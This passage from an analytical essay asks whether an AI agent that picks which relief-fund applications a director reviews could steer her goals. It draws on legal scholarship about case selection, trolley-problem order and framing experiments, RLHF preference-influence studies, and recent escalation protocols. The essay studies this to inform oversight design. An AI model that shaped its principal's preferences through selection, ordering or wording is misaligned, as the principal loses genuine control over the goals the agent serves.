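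The director's situation is closer to an extension of the model in which the consumer has the wrong baseline, *α*. That consumer never fully learns her tastes, and her past bundles determine which goods she blames for her mistake. Likewise, a director who starts with too high an opinion of the average applicant may blame her disappointment on whichever features the agent happens to show her.

### Judges and the cases that reach them

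Judges have made general rules from selected cases for centuries. In common law countries such as England and the United States, a court that settles one dispute also sets a rule for later ones, but it can rule only on disputes that other people bring. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1870 that a merit of the common law was that it decided the case first and determined the principle afterwards. The reasoning is that a real dispute lets a judge see how a rule would affect actual people.

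Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that a real dispute may instead give the judge a distorted picture. His argument has six steps:

1. Judges make law as well as apply it.
2. Law is general. Even a reason for a single decision covers other cases, so a good rule has to suit the whole range of cases it will govern.
3. A judge with one case in front of her tends to overestimate how typical it is.
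4. She also has to decide that case, which draws her towards whatever rule gives the right result in it.
5. The cases that reach higher courts are not a fair sample of the disputes that their rules will cover.
6. Later cases do not reliably correct the mistakes.

Few lawyers now deny that judges make law, and rules are general by definition. The claim about typicality rests on psychology. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane tends to overestimate the risk of another. Schauer adds that the first case may anchor a judge's picture of later ones, and that its most striking features may determine what she looks for in them. A judge may be subject to these tendencies even if she knows about them.

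Courts see an unfair sample of disputes because of the way people decide whether to sue. If the law clearly favours one side, the other usually has good reason to settle, so the disputes that go to trial and appeal are more often those in which both sides think they can win. This also makes bad rules hard to correct. If a court adopts a clear but mistaken rule, the people who would lose under it have little reason to go to court, so judges seldom get a chance to change it. When they do, they are again looking at a single case, which may mislead them in a new way. Schauer also describes the opposite danger. A rule that works 99 per cent of the time may be very good, but a court that mostly sees the other 1 per cent may think the rule needs fixing.

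One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the US Supreme Court decided what kinds of expert testimony trial courts should admit. The expert had blamed a design defect for the failure of a tyre that was worn bald and had been badly repaired more than once. Schauer thinks the court wrote a rule to deal with bogus experts without any serious data on how common they are. Another example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which a public official in Alabama used a libel suit against supporters of the civil rights movement. The court made it much harder for officials to win such suits, and no other country adopted the same rule in the next forty years. Schauer thinks the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule without this case in front of them, though he does not say the rule is wrong.

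Schauer admits that his examples may be unrepresentative. They show that the distortion can happen, but he has no count of how often it does. The psychological evidence also has a gap, because the research he cites on judges, in which initial information pulled their damages awards towards it, concerns single decisions rather than general rules. He argues that vivid examples carry some real information in the experiments too, so the experiments measure the net effect of the information and the distortion. But people who guess at the risk of a hurricane have not heard opposing lawyers argue about what a rule would do, and hearing those arguments might reduce the distortion.

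The problem also arises outside courts. Schauer mentions families, private associations and administrative agencies, where one incident often prompts a new rule. *The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2011) extends the argument to policy in general, including legislation. A policy covers many acts by many people, so whoever makes it needs to know what those acts are like. Before banning mobile phone use at the wheel, for example, a government should find out how many drivers own phones, how they use them, how many accidents result, and how drivers would respond to a ban. One terrible crash may prompt the ban, but it would provide hardly any of this information.

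Schauer and Zeckhauser also point out that appeal courts are badly placed to collect such facts, because they have no investigators and the parties usually have no interest in telling the court about other people's cases. One exception is a repugnant group that claims a right to free speech, which has every reason to tell the court about more sympathetic groups that would benefit if it won. The director could be better off than a judge, because her agent has all 1,000 files and could summarize them for her. But she would be relying on the same agent for the summary, and no applicant appears before her to mention the families she has not seen.

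Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), replied that Schauer overlooks some protections within the common law. She accepts his account of the psychology and agrees that judges should decide cases on narrow grounds and treat new rules as tentative. But judges also read earlier decisions to find out whether a rule already applies, and compare the facts of those cases with the one before them. Sherwin argues that this gives them a wider view, even if there is no other good reason to follow precedent. Courts can also wait until a rule has proved itself in a significant number of cases before they treat it as binding. Like Schauer, Sherwin has no data on how well any of this works.

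Her reply is persuasive to the extent that the earlier cases came from different sources. A court hears from many litigants with opposed interests, and it can read the decisions of judges who heard from other litigants. If the director looks back over her year, she finds 96 suspicious applications that the same agent chose in the same way. Trying to be consistent with her earlier decisions would then strengthen whatever tendency those cases gave her. Files from before the fund had an agent would be more useful.

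Shahshahani (2021) argues in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* that selection can distort a whole area of law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. For at least half a century, courts have developed this protection almost entirely in cases where a criminal defendant wanted to exclude incriminating evidence from the trial. Judges are reluctant to let a guilty person go free. Some of these defendants had confided in undercover informants, and the courts held that people cannot reasonably expect privacy for what they voluntarily tell someone else. Courts later applied this rule to everyone's bank records and the numbers they dial.

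This closely parallels a director who reads mostly suspicious files and then makes rules for all applicants. Shahshahani also discusses a 2013 decision that a group of lawyers, human rights advocates and media organizations could not challenge a surveillance law because the harm they feared was too speculative. As a result, courts do not address the problems of people like them, but may still make rules that apply to them, based on other kinds of cases. Similarly, a strict rule about missing papers will decide the applications of families who have lost their homes, even if the director has never read such an application.

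### Selection that improves the rule

Shahshahani's formal model gives conditions under which selection makes a rule worse and conditions under which it makes the rule better. To illustrate with the relief fund, let *x₁* be the amount of paperwork missing from an application and *x₂* the applicant's need, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Ideally, the director would pay everyone whose need is greater than their missing paperwork. But suppose need is too hard to define in a written rule, so the rule can only set a cut-off, *r*, for missing paperwork. The best cut-off is then 1/2, because it gives the ideal result in more cases than any other.

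Now an application arrives with 0.6 of its paperwork missing and a need of 0.9. Ideally the director would pay, but the best rule refuses. She can pay this family only by raising the cut-off to 0.6 for everybody. The court in the model faces the same choice, and its payoff is

*U = −|r − H| + e·1{d = d_H}*,

where *H* is the best feasible rule (here 1/2), *e* is the importance of getting this case right, and the last factor is 1 if the decision *d* matches the ideal decision *d_H* and 0 if it does not. The court therefore bends the rule whenever the rule gives the wrong result and *e* is greater than the distance it would have to move the cut-off. For this family, the distance is 0.1.

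Bad law thus comes only from cases with some hardship that the rule cannot mention. Among those, the court bends the rule more often for important cases and for cases close to the cut-off, although it moves the rule less for a close case. If *e* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1/2, the court bends the rule for a randomly chosen case with probability 1/6. The average distance from the best rule, including cases where the court doesn't bend it, is 1/48, or about 0.021.

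Shahshahani then adds an impact litigator, a lawyer who chooses cases in order to change the law and does not care who wins any particular one. Such lawyers work for causes on both the left and the right, and the campaign against racial segregation by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People is a famous example. The litigator in the model wants the rule to be as close as possible to her favourite cut-off. She looks at one case and either brings it or passes. If she passes, a random case goes to court and determines the rule.

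Even a litigator with extreme views makes the law better than chance would. If a litigator wants the best rule, the average distance falls from 0.021 to about 0.003. If she wants a cut-off of 1, which would excuse any amount of missing paperwork, it still falls to about 0.012. She brings the many cases that leave the cut-off at 1/2 but refuses to bring those that would lead the court to lower it.

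The extreme litigator's influence still tilts the result. Random cases move the rule up as often as down, so the cut-off averages 1/2, but with her it averages about 0.51. A similar tilt in the director's rule would count as steering, even though the rule would be closer to the best one on average.

The improvement may not last if the litigator can look at more cases. To study this, Shahshahani simplifies the model so that every case has one feature, *x*, and the court always sets the cut-off exactly at *x*. The litigator sees cases one at a time, cannot go back to an earlier one, and has a limited number of passes before a random case goes to court. Working through these rules gives the following average distances from the best cut-off.

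| Litigator's favourite cut-off | No litigator | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Limit with unlimited passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.229 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.259 | 0.274 | 0.300 |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.500 |

With one pass, the litigator mainly rejects cases that would produce a terrible rule by anyone's standards. With more passes, she can also reject good cases that do not suit her, and the rule moves towards her favourite cut-off. Random selection leaves the rule a quarter of the scale from the best cut-off on average, so a litigator with unlimited passes produces a worse rule than random selection if her favourite is more than a quarter of the scale from the best. If her favourite is closer than that, she improves on random selection however many passes she has, though beyond a certain number extra passes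 may reduce the improvement.

The relief fund's agent has far more power over selection than a litigator with a few passes, because it reads all 1,000 applications before it chooses and can go back to any of them. If the applications were spread evenly along the scale, the agent could move the director towards a particular cut-off by choosing an application close to it, usually within about a thousandth of the scale's length. The litigator's power is also limited because other people bring cases when she does not. At the fund, only the two random draws reach the director without the agent choosing them. If the director dropped those draws, and refused families had no way to appeal to her, the agent would control everything she saw.

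In this model, an agent with no favourite cut-off could still leave the director with a worse rule than a random draw of cases would, or than an extremist with one pass would. The litigator improves the law because she avoids many of the cases that would tempt the court to bend it. An agent with an ordinary escalation policy tends to send those cases up, because it escalates the difficult decisions and the ones with the most at stake. In the two-feature version of the model, if every case that reached the court had the maximum importance of 1/2, the average distance from the best rule would double, from 1/48 to 1/24.

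The model also assumes that one case fixes the law permanently, which makes it too pessimistic about the director. She sees 120 applications a year and can change her mind after any of them. This should protect her from a single odd case, but much less from an agent that selects the same kind of case every month.

The court in the model also knows from the start that the best rule is *H*, and it departs from *H* deliberately, to spare someone a hardship. Shahshahani can therefore measure how far each method of selecting cases leaves the law from *H*. A director who is still discovering what she wants does not yet know her own *H*, and if she is constructing her goal from the cases, *H* itself depends on which ones she sees.

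## Order, pairing and wording of cases

After choosing the ten applications the director will read this month, the agent still has to order them, show them singly or side by side, and summarize each one. According to premise 2, these choices also affect what she learns or forms.

The order, pairing and wording of cases could change a principal's verdict on a single family or her general view of missing documents, but only a change in her general view would be steering. Researchers have much more evidence of changed verdicts than of changed principles.

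### Order and the doctrine of double effect

These experiments use the trolley problem, a set of dilemmas in which someone can save several people from a runaway railway vehicle by an act that kills one other person. In the switch case, flipping a switch diverts a boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the push case, the only way to save the five is to push a man with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Most people find pushing the man worse than flipping the switch.

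Under the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The death on the side track is a side effect, because the five would survive even if that track were empty. Pushing the man with the backpack uses him as a means, because the boxcar would not stop without his body. Someone who accepts the doctrine can therefore consistently approve of the switch and condemn the push.

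The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave such cases to professional philosophers and other academics for *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). Some read the switch case first and others the push case, and all of them later said whether they accepted the doctrine. Among the philosophers, 62 per cent of those who read the switch case first endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the push case first.

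The mechanism they proposed has three steps:

1. People condemn the push wherever it comes. They are less sure about the switch, and their verdict on it moves towards what they have just said about the push.
2. People who meet the push first therefore rate the two cases alike more often than people who meet the switch first.
3. People who have rated the cases differently need a principle that separates them, and the doctrine provides one. People who have rated them alike have no use for it.

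If this is right, the philosophers were fitting the principle to their verdicts, when one might expect a philosopher to do the reverse.

The questionnaire also included cases of moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, one of whom kills somebody while the other gets home safely. The order of these cases also affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted. When two pairs of cases were ordered so that both pushed responses in the same direction, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine under one arrangement and 28 per cent under the other.

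The 42-point difference in support for a general principle, among people who study such principles for a living, would be stronger evidence that order can steer people if the results had been consistent. Order affected philosophers' support for the doctrine and for a principle about moral luck, but not for a third principle, about the difference between acting and failing to act. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern.

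### The second study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to reproduce the order effect and then reduce it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half got the push as their other case, and the rest got a "drop" case, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the boxcar's path. The doctrine condemns the drop and the push for the same reason, but the drop involves no physical contact.

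Order again changed the verdicts. The switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first, slightly on the good side of neutral, and 4.2 when it came second, slightly on the bad side. The push's average changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As the proposed mechanism predicts, people were more likely to give both cases the same rating if the switch came second, but their support for the doctrine did not change to match.

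| | Switch first | Push or drop first |
|---|---|---|
| Rated switch and push alike (2015, everyone) | 24% | 45% |
| Rated switch and drop alike (2015, everyone) | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers who endorsed the doctrine, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers who endorsed the doctrine, 2015 | 59% | 62% |
| Non-philosophers who endorsed the doctrine, 2015 | 51% | 58% |

Philosophers were about as susceptible to the order of the cases as other academics were. Those who reported expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion before the experiment, were no less susceptible than other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases alike when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

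Encouraging participants to reflect did not reduce the effect of order either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants did take about twice as long over each case, and were less likely overall to rate the two cases alike (39 per cent against 54).

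The verdicts also have a more charitable reading. Someone who rates the switch after the push has already considered another case, which may have given her a reason to take killing more seriously. If so, she has learned something that people who rated the switch first may learn one case later. This is a very small version of the convergence test. Both groups had seen the same cases by the time they judged the doctrine, and in 2015 the philosophers in the two groups gave nearly the same answer. That result fits the discovery view, though it does not rule out construction.

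The failed replication is stronger evidence against the 2012 result the more similar the two studies were. For all the philosophers in 2015, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two orders runs from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, well short of the earlier difference of 16 points. But half of these philosophers were told to reflect, about half saw the drop instead of the push, and all of them answered questions about disasters before the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers saw the push without special instructions and did not know of earlier research on philosophers' responses to trolley problems. They endorsed the doctrine at almost the same rate in both orders, 55 and 54 per cent, but the group was too small to rule out a real difference of 16 points.

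The choice of cases did affect some principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked whether it is better, worse or the same to harm one person in a personal, face-to-face way when this helps several others. Among philosophers, 32 per cent of those who had seen the drop said the personal way was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen the push. Non-philosophers showed no clear difference here, but they were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect after seeing the push (60 per cent) than the drop (50 per cent). This is odd, because the doctrine treats the two cases alike. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the physical contact made the push look worse, and that people then used the doctrine as a convenient explanation. Similarly, a director who reads a suspicious application with an abusive cover letter might adopt a stricter rule about documents, even though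 it was the letter that put her off.

Two of the four comparisons of this kind gave a clear result, each with a difference of about ten points, and the participants stated their principles within minutes of reading the cases. The evidence that cases can change people's principles is therefore modest, and it is stronger for selection than for order. The evidence that order affects verdicts is much stronger, since the effect appeared in both studies. At the relief fund, this effect matters even if the director's own view of missing documents stays the same. If she refuses the family from the fire just after reading three forgeries, and the agent stores her answer as a standing instruction, it may refuse other families too.

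### Wording, and what carries over from it

The disaster questions in the 2015 study tested framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people, and participants choose between two programmes. The first will save 200 people. The second has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average. Other participants read that 600 people will die under the first programme, which is the same outcome.

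Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced this problem in 1981, and most later studies have found that people are more likely to choose the gamble when the options are described in terms of deaths. In this study, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when their first scenario described people dying, and 32 per cent when it described people being saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. Neither familiarity with framing effects nor the instruction to consider other ways of describing the case made a detectable difference.

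Everyone then judged a second disaster, described with the opposite wording. For those who had started with the disease, it was a nuclear meltdown. In every group, answers moved towards those of people who had seen that opposite wording first, but people who began with lives saved and then read about deaths still gambled less than people who began with deaths. The first wording thus affected their later judgment, much as the first offer did in the experiments on coherent arbitrariness.

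Some of the effect may be reasonable. David Mandel, a psychologist, has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The safe programme would then be better under the first description than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the second scenario should have produced the same pattern as the first, since the words were the same. They add that experts who knew the numbers were meant to be exact should have shown a smaller effect. They accept that some other rational explanation may exist.

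The relief fund could easily face a choice of this form. Suppose the agent can handle the month's 60 urgent cases in two ways. One will certainly get 15 of the families paid by Friday, and the other has a one-in-four chance of getting all 60 paid. The agent's summary could truthfully begin "15 families will be paid by Friday" or "45 families will not be paid by Friday". If the director behaves like the philosophers, she is much more likely to gamble after reading the second version. The experiment did not measure general attitudes to risk, so it cannot show whether the wording would change the director's. But if the agent stored her choice as a standing instruction, it would keep gambling, or keep playing safe, because of how it had phrased one summary.

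### Judging two cases together

People judge the switch case more harshly after seeing the push case, but they still judge the cases one at a time. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay, Cushman and Bazerman, 2017) examines how people judge two dilemmas presented together.

One group got a case in which diverting a boxcar kills one worker and saves three. A second group got a case in which dropping a man through a trapdoor kills him and saves five. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to use at most one of the two switches. With these numbers, each option in the joint case fits a different principle. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should drop the man. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect should divert the boxcar, and someone who thinks it wrong to kill at all should do nothing.

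In the first experiment, which had 300 participants, diverting was more popular than dropping when people saw one case alone, but less popular when they saw both. Of those who saw one case, 75.5 per cent would divert in the diverting case and 41 per cent would drop in the dropping case. Of those who saw both, 18.1 per cent would divert, 44.7 per cent would drop and 37.2 per cent would do neither.

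The fall from 75.5 to 18.1 per cent exaggerates the change, because diverting the boxcar in the joint case also means letting the other five people die. Someone who always wants to save the most lives will divert when that is the only way to save anyone and drop when both are possible, without changing her mind. The published figures allow a rough correction if we assume that everyone holds one of the three principles and never changes it.

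- Only people who want to save the most lives would drop the man, so they make up 41 per cent.
- Those people and the believers in double effect would both divert, and together they make up 75.5 per cent. The believers are therefore 34.5 per cent.
- The remaining 24.5 per cent would never kill.

In the joint case, the three groups should then choose dropping, diverting and neither, respectively, in the same proportions. The next table compares this prediction with what people chose. It includes the second experiment, in which some people said what they would do and others said what they should do.

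| Question | Drop: predicted | Drop: actual | Divert: predicted | Divert: actual | Neither: predicted | Neither: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "would" | 41.0% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 37.2% |
| Second experiment, "would" | 41.4% | 42.5% | 46.1% | 23.0% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| Second experiment, "should" | 38.4% | 45.6% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 27.0% | 35.6% |

In all three comparisons, 16 to 23 per cent fewer of the participants chose to divert than fixed principles would predict, and most of the difference came from more people choosing to do nothing. The groups contained between 56 and 112 people, so one such gap might be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for three in the same direction. Seeing the cases together seems to have moved some people away from the doctrine of double effect.

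Barak-Corren and Bazerman think this happens because comparing cases makes people look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most people" and "do not kill" are easy to state, but the doctrine is not. In an earlier study, most people who had judged the footbridge and the side track differently could not explain why. Comparing the cases may therefore divide people into those who always accept the harm to save more people and those who never do.

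Some of those who did nothing may have been avoiding a hard choice. In the second experiment, participants in the joint condition had to choose again after learning that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 who had first done nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. Barak-Corren and Bazerman warn against concluding that these people's objection to killing was weak.

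This evidence also doesn't show an effect on people's goals. The researchers inferred the principles from choices and did not ask anyone to endorse one, or check whether people who had seen both cases judged later ones differently. But their explanation suggests how pairing could affect decisions at the relief fund. If the agent shows the director the family from the fire on its own, she may excuse the missing papers without needing a general reason. If it shows her that family next to an applicant who simply failed to send any papers, she may look for a rule that covers both. A rule such as "no papers, no grant" is easier to state than one that depends on why the papers are missing.

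Pairing cases can be a safeguard as well as a source of influence, because comparison sometimes leads people to a better rule. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe a hiring experiment by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman. People who assessed candidates one at a time preferred men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones, while people who compared candidates side by side chose based on performance.

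### Changing the answers and leaving the goal alone

In all these experiments, a change in someone's answers might or might not reflect a change in what she wanted. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this ambiguity by fixing the goal in advance. An algorithm that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has to assume something about how people turn their goals into answers. Researchers usually look for the assumption that best fits people, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people to answer as the algorithm assumed they would.

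Their participants learned a simple game in which a van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, most moves cost a point or two, and coins are worth one point each. The participants then compared pairs of short routes and said which was better. They could do this by at least two rules:

- *Score so far* counts only the points the van earned on the route shown.
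- *Best possible final score* adds the most that the van could still earn from where the route ends.

Suppose one route earns 0 points and ends where the van can earn at most 40 more, while another loses 3 points but ends where it can earn up to 48 more. The first route has the better score so far, but the second has the better possible final score, by 45 to 40. Two people with identical goals, who give coins, sheep and the destination the same values, can therefore give opposite answers if one judges by the score so far and the other by the possible final score.

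Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. In one, they displayed the relevant score beside each route, without telling anyone to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate the score and choose by it, with practice and feedback, and then asked which route scored higher. In the third, they changed only the question. Control participants read "Which path do you prefer?", while others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the rule the researchers were promoting.

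| What the researchers changed | Score so far: control group | Score so far: influenced group | Best possible final score: control group | Best possible final score: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on display | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

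Displaying a number had a large effect, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew what each outcome was worth to the participants. Rewording the question added about ten points for one rule and nothing for the other. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to favour one rule made people's answers fit a different rule significantly better, so even a deliberate attempt to influence people may not have the intended effect.

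The display experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the other experiments had only nine or ten, after the researchers excluded many for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the statistical tests treated those answers as independent. Since one person's answers tend to resemble each other, the tests make the results look more certain than they are.

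The interventions appear to have changed only participants' answers. The researchers had taught everyone the value of each outcome beforehand and tested whether they understood it. If an intervention had improved that understanding, participants' answers should have fitted both rules better, but they did not. However, the points were never the participants' own goals, and nobody tested whether the training changed how they made decisions outside the game. The experiment shows that answers can change while a goal stays fixed, but it doesn't show what happens when a goal is less settled.

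Participants did not always agree with the rule they followed. After the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked how often people agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained on the best possible final score averaged 6.3. Those trained on the score so far averaged 4.2, although three-quarters of their answers had followed that rule.

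Influence of this kind can help an agent understand its principal. In most of the experiments, an algorithm that assumed people answered by the promoted rule learned better values for the game from the influenced answers than from the control group's. But if the agent asks the director which of two decisions has the better immediate outcome, and then treats her answer as her view of what is best in the long run, it will store a standing instruction that does not reflect what she wants. This is not steering by the definition used here, because her goal has not changed, but it will still change how the agent decides applications for her.

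## How AI agents decide which decisions to show

Researchers picked the cases in the experiments on order, pairing and wording, but at the relief fund the agent picks them. Systems from 2025 and 2026 give a good idea of the rules it might follow. It might escalate decisions that could go wrong, ask the questions that would teach it most about the director, or show her the decisions it predicts she would object to.

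To compare these rules, suppose the agent has read the month's 1,000 applications and made a provisional decision on each.

| Kind of application | Number | Provisional decision | Agent's confidence that she would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | Pay | 99% |
| Urgent need, missing papers | 60 | Refuse | 80% |
| Signs of fraud | 40 | Pay | 60% |

The agent is unsure about the suspicious applications because it does not know whether their claims are false. The director would refuse any claim she knew to be false, so the agent's doubt is about the facts. With the urgent families, the agent knows the facts but is unsure of her goal. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she would refuse all 60 for their missing papers and a 20 per cent chance that she would pay them all.

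### Escalating what could go wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an agent should ask a person. Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *cₗ* the cost of the person's time, and *c_w* the cost of a wrong decision. Acting alone costs *(1 − p)c_w* on average and asking costs *cₗ*, so the agent should escalate when

*p < 1 − cₗ/c_w*.

If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the threshold is 75 per cent. The agent then sends the director the 40 suspicious applications and refuses all the urgent families itself. If a mistake is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the director receives 100 applications, 60 of them from urgent families. With the same set of applications, a different estimate of how bad mistakes are means she reads mostly about hardship instead of only about suspected fraud.

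Since she has time for only ten applications, the agent could instead send her a fixed share. *LEASH* (2026) describes such a system, in which a weaker agent hands some computer tasks to a stronger one. Its designers set each threshold to hand over roughly a target fraction of tasks, so only the ranking of the uncertainty scores matters. If the fund's agent sends her the 1 per cent of applications it is least sure about, all ten will be suspicious.

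The agent also applies the threshold formula to each decision separately. With the threshold at 75 per cent, asking about one urgent family loses 1 unit and prevents an average loss of 0.8, so the agent does not ask. But its doubts about all 60 families come from one doubt about the director's goal, so a single answer could settle them all and prevent an expected loss of 48 units. The formula has no term for whether a mistake would come from misreading a bank statement or from misunderstanding what the director wants.

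An agent can also use triggers other than confidence. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent escalates if a rule prohibits the action, if nobody could undo it, or if the agent is uncertain whether it is allowed. The fund can rarely recover a payment, but a refused family can apply again, so an agent that escalated only irreversible actions would escalate payments and not refusals. If it drew ten at random from the 940 payments it plans to make, nine or ten would be routine and none would involve an urgent family. A family sleeping in a car might not consider a refusal reversible. An agent with a spending limit would instead escalate the largest grants.

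Some designs come closer to asking about goals. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent decline to decide and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or the limits of its authority. If one of the fund's policies promised families in urgent need money within two days and another forbade payment without papers, the agent could ask the director which mattered more. If the fund had only the policy about papers, the agent would have no such conflict to report. The protocol also lets an agent ask a quick question with a set of options and a default that applies if the director is too busy to answer in time.

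None of these triggers depends on whether the escalated cases resemble the rest. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent mistakes, but it means nobody chose the cases the director sees for what she could learn from them.

### Who controls the rule

According to premise 3, the agent controls which cases its principal meets. In practice, people and software often share this control. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes a customer service system from ServiceNow, a business software company, that passes a conversation to a person when its confidence that it has understood the request falls below a set level, typically around 60 per cent. The company sets that level and the software produces the confidence score, so the company can influence how many conversations reach its staff, but which ones reach them depends on the software.

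Which decisions an agent escalates also depends on the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule had been in similar cases, then estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. If we treat these figures as sharp cut-offs, GPT-5-mini would send the director nothing from the month's pile, while GPT-5-nano would send her every urgent and every suspicious application.

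When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and condition. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 15 points behaves as if its threshold were 15 points lower. With the threshold at 90 per cent, it would stop escalating the urgent families, because it would be 95 per cent sure about them when it should be 80 per cent sure.

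Engineers can correct much of this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model on worked examples of the cost calculation, and it then made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of task it had not trained on, as long as it had the accuracy figures. None of the eight models is among the leading systems of late 2026, so the thresholds may already be out of date. But whether escalating is the right choice in this test depends only on the costs and on how often predictions match people's recorded decisions, so an agent could pass it perfectly while changing what its principal wants.

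People can also take cases without waiting for the software. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm escalated some chats, but workers stepped into others before it did, so to that extent premise 3 was false there. When the algorithm escalated for technical reasons, the workers kept up the quality of service but took 19.1 per cent longer than in comparable chats that people handled throughout. The study measured the length of chats, customers' ratings and how often customers had to try again, so its results don't establish whether the escalated chats changed the workers' idea of good service.

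### Asking the most informative question

An agent that wants to learn its principal's goal can choose the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for investors. By default, the system keeps 200 guesses about the investor's goal, each with a probability. Each guess is a list of weights on things like risk and income, and it implies a ranking of the available portfolios. The system measures how much these rankings disagree by their entropy, *H*, which is zero when they are all the same.

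For each possible question *q*, it considers every answer *o* that the investor might give, how likely that answer is, and how much disagreement would remain afterwards. The expected information gain is

*EIG(q) = H(ranking) − Σₒ P(o) H(ranking | o)*.

After some adjustments, GUIDE asks the question with the highest score.

The fund's agent has only two guesses about the director, that she is strict about papers (80 per cent) or lenient (20 per cent). Its uncertainty is

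*−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits*.

The agent would learn nothing about whether the director is strict or lenient from a routine application, which either kind of director would pay, or from a suspicious one. Her decision on an application from an urgent family would reveal which kind she is, an expected gain of 0.72 bits, so the agent shows her that one first. This improves on the threshold rule, which at 75 per cent would have refused all 60 families without asking her.

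But the agent soon stops showing her these urgent families. If her answers always reflect her goal, one answer is enough. If they reflect it nine times in ten, two refusals in a row will make the agent 99.7 per cent sure that she is strict, and three payments in a row will make it 99.5 per cent sure that she is lenient. After that, the agent would learn almost nothing from showing her another urgent family.

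The calculation assumes that the investor's goal stays the same while she answers. In GUIDE, an answer changes the probability of each guess but not the guesses themselves. The system sometimes refreshes its set of guesses, but it then goes back through the log of everything she has said, so her first answer still counts as evidence about what she wants at the end. Suppose judging a case changes her weights from *w* to *h(w, q)*. The uncertainty after her answer is then about *h(w, q)*, but the formula subtracts it from the earlier uncertainty about *w*, as if the two were the same goal.

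The director may have no settled view about missing papers. She might refuse the first family because an auditor telephoned that morning, and the second to be consistent. The agent would then assign a 99.7 per cent probability to her being strict. If the auditor had not called, she might have paid the first family and then two more for consistency, and the agent would assign almost as high a probability to her being lenient. In either case it would stop asking, and its records would not show that it had helped to create the goal it inferred.

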